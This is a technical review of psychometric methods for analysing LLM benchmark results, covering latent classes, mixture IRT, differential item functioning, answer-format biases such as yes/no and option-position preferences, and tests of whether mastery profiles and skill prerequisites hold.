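The ability $\theta_i$ is language model $i$'s overall strength. The shift $\delta_{jm}$ makes item $j$ easier or harder for members of class $m$ than their ability predicts, and it is zero for every item in one reference class. If a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50% in the reference class and 73% in a class with a shift of 1. Psychometricians call such a shift differential item functioning (DIF), and here it occurs between unobserved groups.

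Rost introduced the approach in 1990 for the Rasch model. More recently, *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) fitted an IRT model with one, two and three latent classes to 25 mathematics items for fourth-graders. Two classes fitted best, with a BIC of 15,637 compared with 15,677 for one class and 15,653 for three, even though the model already allowed for differences in ability.

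Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* that different parameter values in the formula can fit the data equally well. If every discrimination is 1, lowering the ability of everyone in a class by 1 and raising all of the class's shifts by 1 leaves every predicted answer the same. The data therefore cannot show whether the class is weaker or every item is harder for it. If discriminations can also differ between classes, the data cannot determine the spread of abilities within a class either.

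An analyst can separate ability from shifts by choosing in advance some items whose shifts must be zero. Wallin and Huang instead penalise the size of the shifts, which favours solutions where most are zero. This works if a class has shifts on a small share of the items, but the separation becomes unreliable if it has them on most. They add that interpreting the classes requires outside evidence.

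Mixture IRT seems well suited to studying benchmark contamination. A language model that saw some of the questions in training should do better on them than its ability predicts, and nobody knows for certain which models saw them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes the problem this way, but instead of inferring the groups, it compares scores on each item's original wording with scores on a paraphrase, where memorised text should help less. Release date would be a poor substitute for the hidden group, because newer models are both more exposed to the questions and more capable.

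### Classes made by copies

Latent class analysis attributes every association between items to class membership. When answers are related for another reason, such as two questions sharing a passage, the algorithm can only account for it by adding or distorting classes. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) gives an example where one pair of dependent questions doubles the number of classes. Adding enough classes always removes the dependence, because eventually each possible answer pattern has its own class, but by then the model is overfitted and impossible to interpret.

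In the 2,765 by 903 matrix, just three copies of one question would be enough for an extra class to lower BIC, if half of the language models got all three right and the other half got all three wrong. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) offers a more flexible model that finds blocks of related items and allows answers within a block to depend on each other. An analyst could also remove near-duplicate questions before fitting the model.

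Related language models cause a different problem. Fine-tunes of one base model share its strengths and errors, so they can form a separate class, and its profile may well cross those of other classes. In the same matrix, sixty fine-tunes would be enough for such a class to lower BIC if they had a 70% chance of a correct answer on half of the items and 30% on the rest, while all other models had 50% on every item. The class would be real in that its members answer alike, but it would reflect their shared base model, and its size would depend on how many fine-tunes users had uploaded. Tabulating the classes against base models reveals this quickly.

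### Sorting individual outputs

The best evidence on how badly dependence can mislead a latent class model of AI data comes from a study of repeated verdicts, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025). Seven language models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. The latent class model had two hidden classes, correct and incorrect answers, and the study used human labels to measure how well it recovered them.

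The standard latent class model assumes that the ten verdicts on an answer are independent once the answer's class is known, but they were strongly dependent. On the half of the experiment with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A judge that almost always repeats its verdict will usually accept an answer either zero or ten times out of ten. If the verdicts were independent, such consistency would mean that the judge hardly ever errs, so the fitted error rates fall towards zero. The standard model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the true rate.

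Zhang and Martinez added one parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the balanced data, the intervals for that error rate then contained the true figure in about 90% of cases. The parameter requires at least five verdicts per answer. Even with this parameter, the estimated classes separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, on average, when the language model judging them accepted correct answers less often than incorrect ones or at most 20 percentage points more often.

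Asking several different language models instead of repeating one helps less than one would expect from the number of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that if shared training data can make the errors depend on each other in any way, the usual latent class argument no longer determines the error rates, and the data yield only a range for them.

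Any number of classes can also be wrong if the trait being measured is continuous. *AGORA* (2026) presents a method for combining ratings from several AI judges and compares it with a model that gives each rating category its own class. If the quality of the rated texts is continuous, that model can only find the set of classes that best fits the data, however many ratings it has.

### Sorting items by pass rate

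When a language model answers each question in a benchmark repeatedly, it passes some questions nearly always and others nearly never. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) models the spread of these pass rates as a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which are flexible curves for values between 0 and 1. It uses BIC to choose the number of distributions. If a benchmark had an easy group and a hard group of questions, the fit could show two components.

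Across 104 pairings of a language model with a benchmark, and with different numbers of attempts per question, BIC was lowest with a single component in 95% of the fits. The exception was a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, where 57% of the fits had more than one component. On that set, every fit with five attempts per question had a single component, but three quarters of those with 35 or more attempts had at least two. The number of groups therefore partly reflects how much data the analyst has collected. A second component also may not represent a distinct kind of question, since it may only help the model fit a skewed distribution.

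Tironi and colleagues wanted to forecast performance, and the number of components matters little for that purpose. Using five attempts at each of the 3,600 questions, they estimated performance over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for extrapolating each question's raw pass rate. Their method gives each question a single pass rate, so the groups it finds can differ only in difficulty. Finding questions that suit some language models and not others requires answers from many models.

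### Sorting language models

Few studies, if any, have fitted an unrestricted latent class model or mixture IRT to a benchmark's response matrix to find groups of language models. Liu and colleagues' DINA analysis uses a restricted latent class model, but it needs a Q-matrix. Researchers have also applied latent class analysis to the people who use language models. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), for example, found four types of learner.

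One obstacle, which Federiakin points out, is that benchmarks have more items, and hence more parameters to estimate, than there are language models. He lists latent class analysis among the tools of psychometrics, but because of this obstacle he analysed average scores per benchmark with continuous factors. This rules out finding groups of items within a benchmark.

Others keep the single items but also use continuous scales. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits several continuous factors to the answers of 5,055 language models to 858 items from different benchmarks. It interprets three of them as quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to misconceptions. The leading items for these factors come largely from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively, so a search for classes in the same matrix might mostly recover the benchmark each item came from.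 Luo and colleagues also place language models and items on a continuous map, where items group partly by the letter of the correct answer, such as A or C.

The closest thing to a published typology of language models uses a simpler method on very little data. *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (2025) grouped eleven models by their average ratings on ten criteria, such as usefulness and accuracy. It used k-means, which assigns each model to the cluster with the nearest average. The researchers set the number of clusters to three, and the clusters had one, six and four members. The study reports highly significant differences between them, but k-means chooses clusters to differ as much as possible on those same ratings, so the tests are not evidence that three types exist.

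Many leaderboard entries list a model's base model, size and type of tuning, and it may be better to start by grouping models on this information than by looking for hidden classes. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compared the two approaches on data from a mathematics exam. Splitting the students by recorded characteristics identified the subgroups better than a mixture of two Rasch models, which used only the answers and gave each student partial membership in both classes.

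## Telling a difference in skill from an effect of answer format

A hidden group can be statistically real and still have nothing to do with the skill that an analyst names it after. Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), provides an extreme example. Each question describes a chain of people who vouch for or accuse one another, and asks whether the last one tells the truth. Luo and colleagues list how many questions three language models got right, split by the correct answer:

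| | "Yes" is correct (122 items) | "No" is correct (128 items) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 91.6% |

The records show only whether each answer was right, but the obvious explanation is that BgGPT answered "Yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No". A latent class analysis could easily put the two models in separate classes, each with a high success rate on the items where the other's is low. An analyst who read the items might conclude that one class is good at confirming claims and the other at refuting them, even though neither model may be able to do the task at all.

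A milder preference has a similar effect. Suppose a language model knows the answer to half the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing "No" 80% of the time. It will get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% right when the answer is "No" and 60% when it is "Yes". A second model with the same knowledge but the opposite preference will get 60% right when the answer is "No" and 90% when it is "Yes".

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions across 12 open models. To correct it, the researchers averaged the log-probability a model gave to each option over 100 questions with equal numbers of each answer, then subtracted these averages from the model's log-probabilities on all other questions. Before the correction, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the same word about 91% of the time on a reading test and scored 59.0%, while the instruction-tuned version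 scored 86.6%. After the correction, they scored 87.9% and 88.7%. A skill profile based on the original answers would have shown a large gain in reading comprehension from instruction tuning, but almost all of that gain came from the base model's preference for one word. On four-option MMLU questions, the same correction changed each model's accuracy by less than one point.

### Language models and items on one map

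Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, introduced a response model that can reveal such patterns without a list of skills or a fixed number of classes. The latent space item response model gives every test taker and every item a position on a map. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the log-odds of a right answer are

$$\ln\frac{P(X_{ij}=1)}{1-P(X_{ij}=1)}=\theta_i+\beta_j-\lVert z_i-w_j\rVert .$$

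Here $\theta_i$ is the language model's overall level, $\beta_j$ is the item's easiness, and the last term is the distance between the language model's position $z_i$ and the item's position $w_j$. If $\theta_i+\beta_j=1$, the chance of success is 62% at a distance of 0.5 and 27% at a distance of 2. Without the distance term, this is the Rasch model. The positions therefore describe which items suit which language models, after allowing for overall level and easiness.

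In an example from Jeon and colleagues, two pupils solve only the three algebra items on a test and two others solve only the three geometry items. The map places each pair near the items they solved. But the researchers also produced two separate clusters in a simulation that included no skills. For half of the respondents, they made the answers to the first seven items depend on one another, and for the other half they did the same with the last seven items. The analyst therefore still has to find out what a cluster on the map means.

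Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BBH items. The 250 items in the Navigation task, which ask whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, formed two clusters, one of the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and one of the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 42.0% on this task, the score it would get by always answering "Yes". That may be a coincidence, but a CDM with a skill called "following directions" would probably classify the model as lacking it.

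To measure the grouping across BBH, Luo and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and computed the share $O$ that had the same correct answer. They then shuffled the correct answers within each task to find the share $N$ expected by chance. Their alignment score,

$$A=\frac{O-N}{1-N},$$

is 0 at chance level and 1 if all neighbours share the item's answer. It was 0.96 for Yes/No items but only 0.37 for items with letter answers, which make up 71% of the benchmark.

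Other differences appear between whole tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug have nearly equal total scores, but one is stronger on adjective order and the other on three-object logical deduction. This looks much more like a difference in skill than the reversal between the two Mistral 7B variants does. That reversal occurred within one task, Ruin Names, where one variant led by about 30 percentage points on items with the correct answer "A" and the other led by about 35 on "C" items, so their totals nearly matched. The contrast between OpenBuddy and Smaug would be even more convincing if it held separately for each correct letter, but Luo and colleagues do not report that breakdown.

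### Scoring the same answers in three ways

The clusters on the map could also reflect content, since recognising that a route returns to its start may take different reasoning from recognising that it does not. To isolate the effect of scoring, Luo and colleagues ran 18 language models on 2,399 items from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. They computed how likely each model was to produce each option and took the likeliest as its answer, under three protocols:

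| Protocol | Option as shown in the prompt | Continuation whose likelihood counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text without labels | bottlenose dolphin | bottlenose dolphin |
| Text with labels | (B) bottlenose dolphin | bottlenose dolphin |
| Labels | (B) bottlenose dolphin | (B) |

With identical prompts, scoring the answer labels instead of the answer text raised the alignment score by 0.063 for 17 of the 18 models (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Including the eighteenth, a very small model that scored near chance, increased the difference to 0.091. Printing the labels while still scoring the text did not raise alignment. Because the questions were the same throughout, some of the grouping must come from the scoring.

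This is good evidence that a format effect exists, but the effect explains only a small part of the grouping in BBH. These comparisons cover only items with at least three options, so they do not test the Yes/No clusters in Navigation. Text scoring is also biased against longer options, because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole option.

The researchers also swapped the labels while keeping the options in the same order. The language models chose the same option 57% of the time, the same label 19% of the time, and neither 24% of the time. Most choices did not follow the label, although some may have followed the option's position, which did not change.

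### Adding terms for the correct answer

The next step was to put the answer effect into the formula. Luo and colleagues added a term $\delta_{i,c}$ for language model $i$ on items whose correct answer is $c$, so that a model can have, for example, a bonus on "Yes" items and a penalty on "No" items. One version has 41 such terms per language model, one for each answer. Another has 123, one for each combination of task and answer. They refitted the whole map each time and measured the alignment that remained:

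| Correct answers | No answer terms | 41 terms | 123 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True/False | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid/Invalid | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letters | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Some of this fall is automatic, because the new terms absorb any difference between answers, including real differences in skill. The number answers all come from Object Counting, where a larger answer means more objects to count. A language model that miscounts when there are more than ten objects will get low terms for the large numbers, even though the cause is poor counting rather than the answer format.

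The map still adds useful information when the response model includes answer terms. In a separate test with 100 language models, Luo and colleagues hid about 10% of the answers and predicted them from the rest, repeating this ten times with different answers hidden. Adding the map to a response model that already had terms for each task and answer lowered the average log loss from 0.354 to 0.332, which means the typical probability given to the observed outcome rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. The improvement was small but appeared in all ten rounds. It applies to new answers from the same models on the same items, and it doesn't establish whether the remaining pattern reflects skills.

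The answer terms have a much larger effect on rankings. A fine-tune of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. In the version with 41 terms, the Phi fine-tune ranks 396th and the DeepSeek model 344th when the score includes the answer terms' contribution. Removing that contribution and leaving every other estimate unchanged moves the Phi fine-tune down to 814th and the DeepSeek model up to 97th. The median change across language models is 61 places.

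The second ranking does not establish the true order of ability. As with the shifts in mixture IRT, the data cannot fully separate a language model's answer terms from its overall level, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Luo and colleagues make each model's 41 terms add up to zero, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Seventeen of the 41 terms are for numbers from Object Counting, which has only 4% of the items. DeepSeek scored 61.2% on that task and Phi 39.2%, so the choice of zero point probably explains much of DeepSeek's rise. If the terms instead averaged zero over the items, leaving them out would not change any model's score. With 123 terms, which give the numbers less weight, Phi ranks 615th and DeepSeek 229th.

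The 18-model experiment is another reason for caution. Among the 17 models, rankings from label scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings from text scoring without labels. When the researchers added label terms and left them out of the score, the correlation fell to 0.88. The terms help locate a format effect, but they do not recover the ranking another format would have produced.

### Differential item functioning with known groups

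Psychometricians face the same choice of zero point whenever they study differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes this from "impact", a difference between the groups in ability itself. If small language models do worse than large ones on every yes/no question, the difference may be impact. It is DIF if they do worse only when the answer is "Yes", even compared with large models of equal ability.

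For test takers in group $g$, the two-parameter IRT formula becomes

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big((a_j+u_{jg})\theta_i+d_j+\delta_{jg}\big),$$

where $d_j$ is the item's easiness and $\delta_{jg}$ is a shift like the one in mixture IRT. If $u_{jg}$ is not zero, the size of the effect also depends on ability. Both are zero in the reference group.

To separate ability from DIF, the analyst must assume that some items, called anchors, have no shift. Wallin and Huang show what happens when an anchor is badly chosen. Suppose that five Rasch items have true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in one group. If the analyst uses the fifth item as the anchor, the estimated shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher. The analyst would then wrongly flag the three unshifted items and miss the item with the largest shift. Both solutions fit the answers equally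 well. A penalty on the shifts would select the correct solution here, but it could fail if a format effect changed the difficulty of most items in the benchmark.

Dhar and colleagues carried out a DIF analysis with a known grouping, the language of the question. They gave 102 language models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each language. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages ranged from 2.8 to 91.8 places. They used the quarter of the problems with the steadiest ranks as anchors, aligned each language's difficulty scale with the English one, and tested the remaining problems for shifts. They concluded that the instability came from particular items, not from the language as a whole. But they chose the anchors using the same answers. If translation had made all the anchors harder by the same amount, the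 analysis would have attributed this to lower ability in that language.

### Why hidden classes are not evidence of DIF

When nobody knows the groups, the analyst can estimate them with mixture IRT. Finding two classes does not establish DIF, because the classes may differ only in ability. Let $f_g(\theta)$ be the distribution of ability in class $g$ and $\pi_g$ the share of test takers in that class. If the items work the same way in every class, the probability of a pattern of answers $x$ is

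$$\sum_g \pi_g\int P(x\mid\theta)\,f_g(\theta)\,d\theta=\int P(x\mid\theta)\,\bar f(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad \bar f(\theta)=\sum_g\pi_g f_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary IRT model with one population and an unusual ability distribution. On a leaderboard with many weak small models and many strong large ones, that distribution has two peaks. Standard IRT software often assumes a single bell curve, so adding a second class could improve the fit even if no item had DIF.

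Wallin and Huang therefore recommend comparing three response models. The first is ordinary IRT, the second adds classes that differ only in ability, and the third also allows some items to shift between classes. There is evidence of DIF only if the third model fits better than the second. In the two-class analysis of fourth-grade mathematics in *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, only one item shifted between classes. The classes differed mainly in ability and closely matched the pupils' countries, which the researchers knew independently of the answers.

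Even when a shift is well established, its cause still has to be found. BgGPT's pattern on Web of Lies could come from a preference for the word "Yes", a fault in the scoring program or, less plausibly, an inability to recognise liars. All three would produce the same item scores. In education, Wallin and Huang suggest reviewing the item's content, interviewing test takers and studying how they worked. Language models allow a more direct test, because an evaluator can change the question and ask again without the model remembering its first attempt. Asking whether the last person lies, instead of whether they tell the truth, swaps the correct answers but requires almost the same reasoning. If BgGPT then got the other half of the items right, the preference for "Yes" would be the best explanation.

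### Four checks, in order

**1. Rotating the options.** *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asks each question once per rotation (ABCD, DABC, CDAB, BCDA), so every option appears once in each position. A language model that always picks A then averages 25% on every four-option item, and a latent class based on that habit disappears. In tests of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer was at the best letter than at the worst, counting only benchmarks with at least three options.

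With this design, the unevenness of the letters a model chooses is exactly the product of two numbers:

$$\text{unevenness}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{positional skew}.$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions, and unevenness is the same measure over all questions. A model that picks A on 20% of four-option questions regardless of content, and chooses the same option in every rotation on the rest, has a flip rate of 0.2, a skew of 0.433 and an unevenness of 0.087. Another model could have the same unevenness with four times the flip rate and a quarter of the skew, and far more of its cells in the response matrix would depend on option order.

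Some corrections create a new problem for diagnosis. Multiplying each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order cut the gap from 16.7 points to 8.2 and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, and those consistent errors could look like missing skills in a CDM.

Shuffling the options also needs a control, because answers can change even when the order stays the same. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol and five other generative models at low reasoning effort on 1,700 questions. When they reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol missed 56 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 62 it had previously missed, so its results changed on 118 questions but its total rose by only six. But when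 they asked each question eight times in the original order, the model still changed its choice at least once on 18% of them. Most of the instability was ordinary randomness, since varying the order across eight presentations raised the share of questions with a changed choice by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over plain repetition for the six models.

Yes/No questions need to be reworded in the way suggested for Web of Lies, because putting "Yes" second does not change which word is correct.

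**2. Rescoring by text.** The way an evaluator extracts answers can change the order of a leaderboard, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found for MMLU. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replace the option letters with identical dashes, ask the language model to write out its answer, and match that answer to the option closest in meaning. They tested this on 1,000 questions made of random words, where chance is 25%. With letters, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95% by copying the pattern of correct answers in the prompt's examples. With dashes, several fell close to chance, though others stayed around 50%. On real benchmarks, the change lowered accuracy only slightly and cut the variance between option orders to about a third. An analyst should read a sample of the matches, because options with opposite meanings can have similar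 wording.

**3. Adding format terms.** If a pattern survives both changes, the analyst can add terms for the correct answer, as Luo and colleagues did, and perhaps for the length of the options. The analyst should state how the zero point was chosen, such as by giving every item equal weight, and report results under at least one alternative. Terms estimated for one model or prompt transfer poorly to another. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction kept at least 80% of its benefits in only 10% of cases when reused on a different model from the same family, 10% with a different prompt, and 22% on a different dataset.

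**4. Refit.** The last step is to refit the CDM or latent class model to the new scores, using the same language models and items. If a class disappears, it was probably a product of the answer format. For a skill, a simple version of this check is to group items by their correct answer and estimate mastery separately in each group. For example, a language model that follows directions well should do so whether or not the route leads back to the start.

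## Testing whether profiles are stable and skill labels hold

A mastery profile that stays the same when the answer format changes may still be an artifact of how the response model was fitted, or its skills may be mislabeled. Refitting the model reveals fitting artifacts. Mislabeled skills are harder to detect, but an analyst can check whether the skills depend on one another as their names imply, and whether mastery estimated from some benchmarks predicts answers on others.

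### Refitting the response model

Arda and colleagues trained their neural CDM five times from different random starting values. For each of the 100 skills, they correlated the language models' mastery values between runs, and the average correlation was 0.96. They did the same with IRTNet, a neural form of multidimensional IRT that has no Q-matrix and describes each language model by 232, 512 or 1,024 unnamed numbers. Its average correlation was about 0.00.

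The zero is less serious than it looks, because the axes of such a model are arbitrary. In ordinary multidimensional IRT, the log-odds of a right answer depend on a sum in which each ability is multiplied by the item's discrimination for that ability. For a language model with abilities (2, 0) and an item with discriminations (1, 1), the sum is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the abilities to (1.41, 1.41) and the discriminations to (0, 1.41), but the sum is still 2. The predictions are the same, yet the language model now seems equally strong in two abilities instead of strong in only one. Different runs can settle on different rotations.

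A Q-matrix with single-skill items removes this freedom by fixing the axes. An item that needs only skill A might have discriminations (1, 0). The same rotation would turn them into (0.71, 0.71), giving the item a weight on skill B that the Q-matrix sets to zero.

But rotation explains only part of IRTNet's instability. When Arda and colleagues rotated each run to match another as closely as possible, the correlation rose to 0.43 with 232 numbers per language model, 0.17 with 512 and 0.10 with 1,024. IRTNet can probably fit the same answers in many different ways because it has so many free numbers.

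The correlation of 0.96 between runs is good evidence that the fitting is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the skill names are right. Swapping the names "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints" in the finished Q-matrix would leave every estimate and correlation unchanged. The correlation also doesn't show that the skills differ from one another. It would still be 0.96 if overall strength accounted for 96% of the variation in each skill's estimates and the rest were noise. A more demanding check would subtract each language model's overall level before correlating.

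The five runs also shared one Q-matrix, so they do not test the steps that produced it. Those steps look less stable. Two runs of the tagger on the same questions gave labels with a word overlap of only 0.73. The clusters of labels are also poorly separated. With 50 clusters, their silhouette score was 0.053, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that an average phrase is as close to the neighbouring cluster as to its own. K-means scored 0.144, but Arda and colleagues chose the lower-scoring method because its clusters gave better predictions. They did not test how far the profiles would change with a different tagging prompt or text embedding. To test this, an analyst would have to repeat the procedure from tagging onwards, match the skills in the two Q-matrices and compare the profiles.

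### Prerequisites

An analyst can also test what skill labels imply. If one skill is addition and another is multiplication, few test takers should have the second without the first. Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, formalizes such prerequisites. It starts from a set of concepts and a list of each concept's prerequisites. A knowledge state is the set of concepts a learner has mastered, and it is valid only if it includes the prerequisites of every concept in it.

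Suppose linear equations are a prerequisite for both quadratic equations and systems of equations. Of the eight possible sets of these three concepts, five are valid: none of them, linear only, linear with quadratic, linear with systems, and all three. These five sets form the knowledge space. A CDM with the same prerequisite rule would exclude the other three mastery profiles.

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether language models follow such an order. They gave eight language models 4,118 mathematics questions for which they had recorded answers from 18,066 students. The concepts and their prerequisites came from New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 concepts. GPT-4.1 mini tagged each question with concepts, first choosing relevant groups and then concepts within them. Question A counts as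 a prerequisite of question B if every concept A needs is a prerequisite of some concept B needs. On average, a question has 16.4 prerequisite questions.

For each question $q$ that a test taker got right, the prerequisite satisfaction ratio is

$$\text{PSR}(q)=\frac{\text{number of prerequisites of } q \text{ answered correctly}}{\text{number of prerequisites of } q}.$$

If a language model solves a question with 16 prerequisites and gets 12 of those right, the ratio is 0.75. The theory predicts a ratio close to 1, apart from guesses and slips. These are the results for five of the language models and the students. The average gives every prerequisite equal weight.

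| Test taker | Accuracy | Average ratio | Solved questions with all prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 48.2% |
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 72.7% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the language models' knowledge does not follow the human structure. The table supports this conclusion more strongly than the raw ratios suggest, because the ratios need a correction for chance. If getting a question right were unrelated to getting its prerequisites right, the average ratio would equal the accuracy on the prerequisites, which should be close to the overall accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average ratio and the overall accuracy differ by less than one point, so its success on a question is almost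 unrelated to its success on the prerequisites. For the students, the difference is 14 points.

The last column is a weaker basis for comparison, although the paper emphasizes it most. Qwen3 80B and the students have nearly the same average ratio, about 0.94, but very different shares of perfect ratios. The students had attempted only some of the questions, and the paper does not report how many prerequisites a typical student had tried. If each prerequisite independently has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37% with 16 prerequisites and 73% with five. So students who had attempted about five prerequisites per question would produce the observed 72.7% even if their knowledge were no more orderly than Qwen3's.

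### Does a stronger test taker know everything a weaker one knows?

Language models might have an order of their own that differs from the curriculum. Cui and colleagues reasoned that if they shared one, a stronger model should solve nearly everything that a weaker one solves. With $K_1$ and $K_2$ as the sets of questions two test takers got right, the overlap is

$$O=\frac{|K_1\cap K_2|}{\min(|K_1|,|K_2|)},\qquad O_{\text{norm}}=\frac{O-p}{1-p},$$

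where $p$ is the accuracy of the stronger one. The correction is needed because a test taker with 80% accuracy will, by chance alone, solve about 80% of whatever another has solved. Suppose that out of 100 questions the weaker solves 60, the stronger solves 80, and they have 54 in common. The raw overlap is 54/60 = 0.9, and the corrected one is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5. Zero is the level expected by chance, and 1 means that the stronger test taker solved everything the weaker one did.

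The corrected overlap between groups of students was close to 1. It was lower among the open language models, and only 0.38 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. Before correction, GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91% of the questions that Claude solved, compared with 85% expected by chance. Cui and colleagues suggest that the open models overlap more than Claude and GPT-4.1 mini do because they share training data.

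The students' result, however, comes from a different calculation. The researchers sorted students into three groups by accuracy (0.64, 0.80 and 0.89 on average) and credited a group with a question if more than half of its members who tried it got it right. This averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each student. If each student's answers were independent coin tosses, weighted by the difficulty of the question and the strength of the group, two individual students would agree only to the extent that some questions are easier than others. The groups would still nest perfectly, meaning that stronger groups would be credited with every question credited to a weaker one. A fair comparison would be between individual students and individual language models, on questions that both had attempted. It would also help to run each language model twice, since the overlap between the two runs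 would show how much of the shortfall is due to randomness.

Low overlap is also consistent with knowledge space theory. One learner may know linear and quadratic equations, while another knows linear equations and systems of equations. Both states are valid, even though each learner knows something the other doesn't, like U and V in the toy test. If every stronger language model solved everything that weaker ones solved, the total score would determine which questions a model had got right, and a diagnosis would add nothing. Imperfect nesting is therefore mildly encouraging for cognitive diagnosis, as long as it isn't just noise.

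In a third experiment, Cui and colleagues showed the language models three solved examples before each question. Examples of prerequisites changed accuracy by −0.56 points for Qwen2.5 7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5 32B and +0.50 for Qwen3 80B. Examples that shared a concept with the question, or had similar wording, helped more, and random examples often did as well as prerequisites. The researchers take this as a sign of pattern matching, but a model that already has the prerequisites gains little from seeing them again. The experiment also included no students, so nobody knows whether they would have behaved differently.

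### Tags, difficulty and the human yardstick

The tags are a source of error. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that 317 (79.3%) had correct tags. A prerequisite link depends on the tags of two questions, so if errors are independent, both questions would be tagged correctly for only about 63% of links. One question asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road, one every 4 metres, with none at either end. GPT-4.1 mini tagged it as measuring an object by laying copies of a shorter one end to end, although the hard part is seeing that six gaps leave room for only five trees.

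Bad tags probably don't explain the gap, because the students' ratios depend on the same tags. On the checked questions alone, the students had all prerequisites right 81.6% of the time and Qwen3 80B 55.7%, a gap of 26 points instead of 25. Both shares were higher partly because these questions had fewer prerequisites, 7.7 on average. This check doesn't address the problem of unattempted prerequisites.

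Difficulty is a more serious rival explanation, because a high ratio could come from an ordinary ranking by difficulty, without one concept depending on another. Schools teach prerequisites first and practise them longest, so prerequisite questions tend to be easier for students. Cui and colleagues accept that a prerequisite question is sometimes harder than the question that depends on it. The tree question, for example, may count as a prerequisite for later questions about length, but a language model can miss it without having any trouble with length. One could test the difficulty explanation by replacing each prerequisite with an unrelated question that is equally hard for the same kind of test taker and checking whether the ratio falls. The paper does not include this comparison.

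Whether human prerequisites should apply to language models at all is also debatable. Cui and colleagues argue that they should, because the dependencies belong to mathematics, not human minds. In their example, a language model that fails 3 + 3 but solves 3 × 3 has probably memorised the product. The argument is convincing for addition and multiplication, but less so for a whole school curriculum, whose order also reflects what children can manage at a given age. *Position* (2025) argues more generally against using human tests on AI systems. A test's structure was established on people, and even the trait it measures may depend on having a body and a social life, so researchers have to validate both again for language models.

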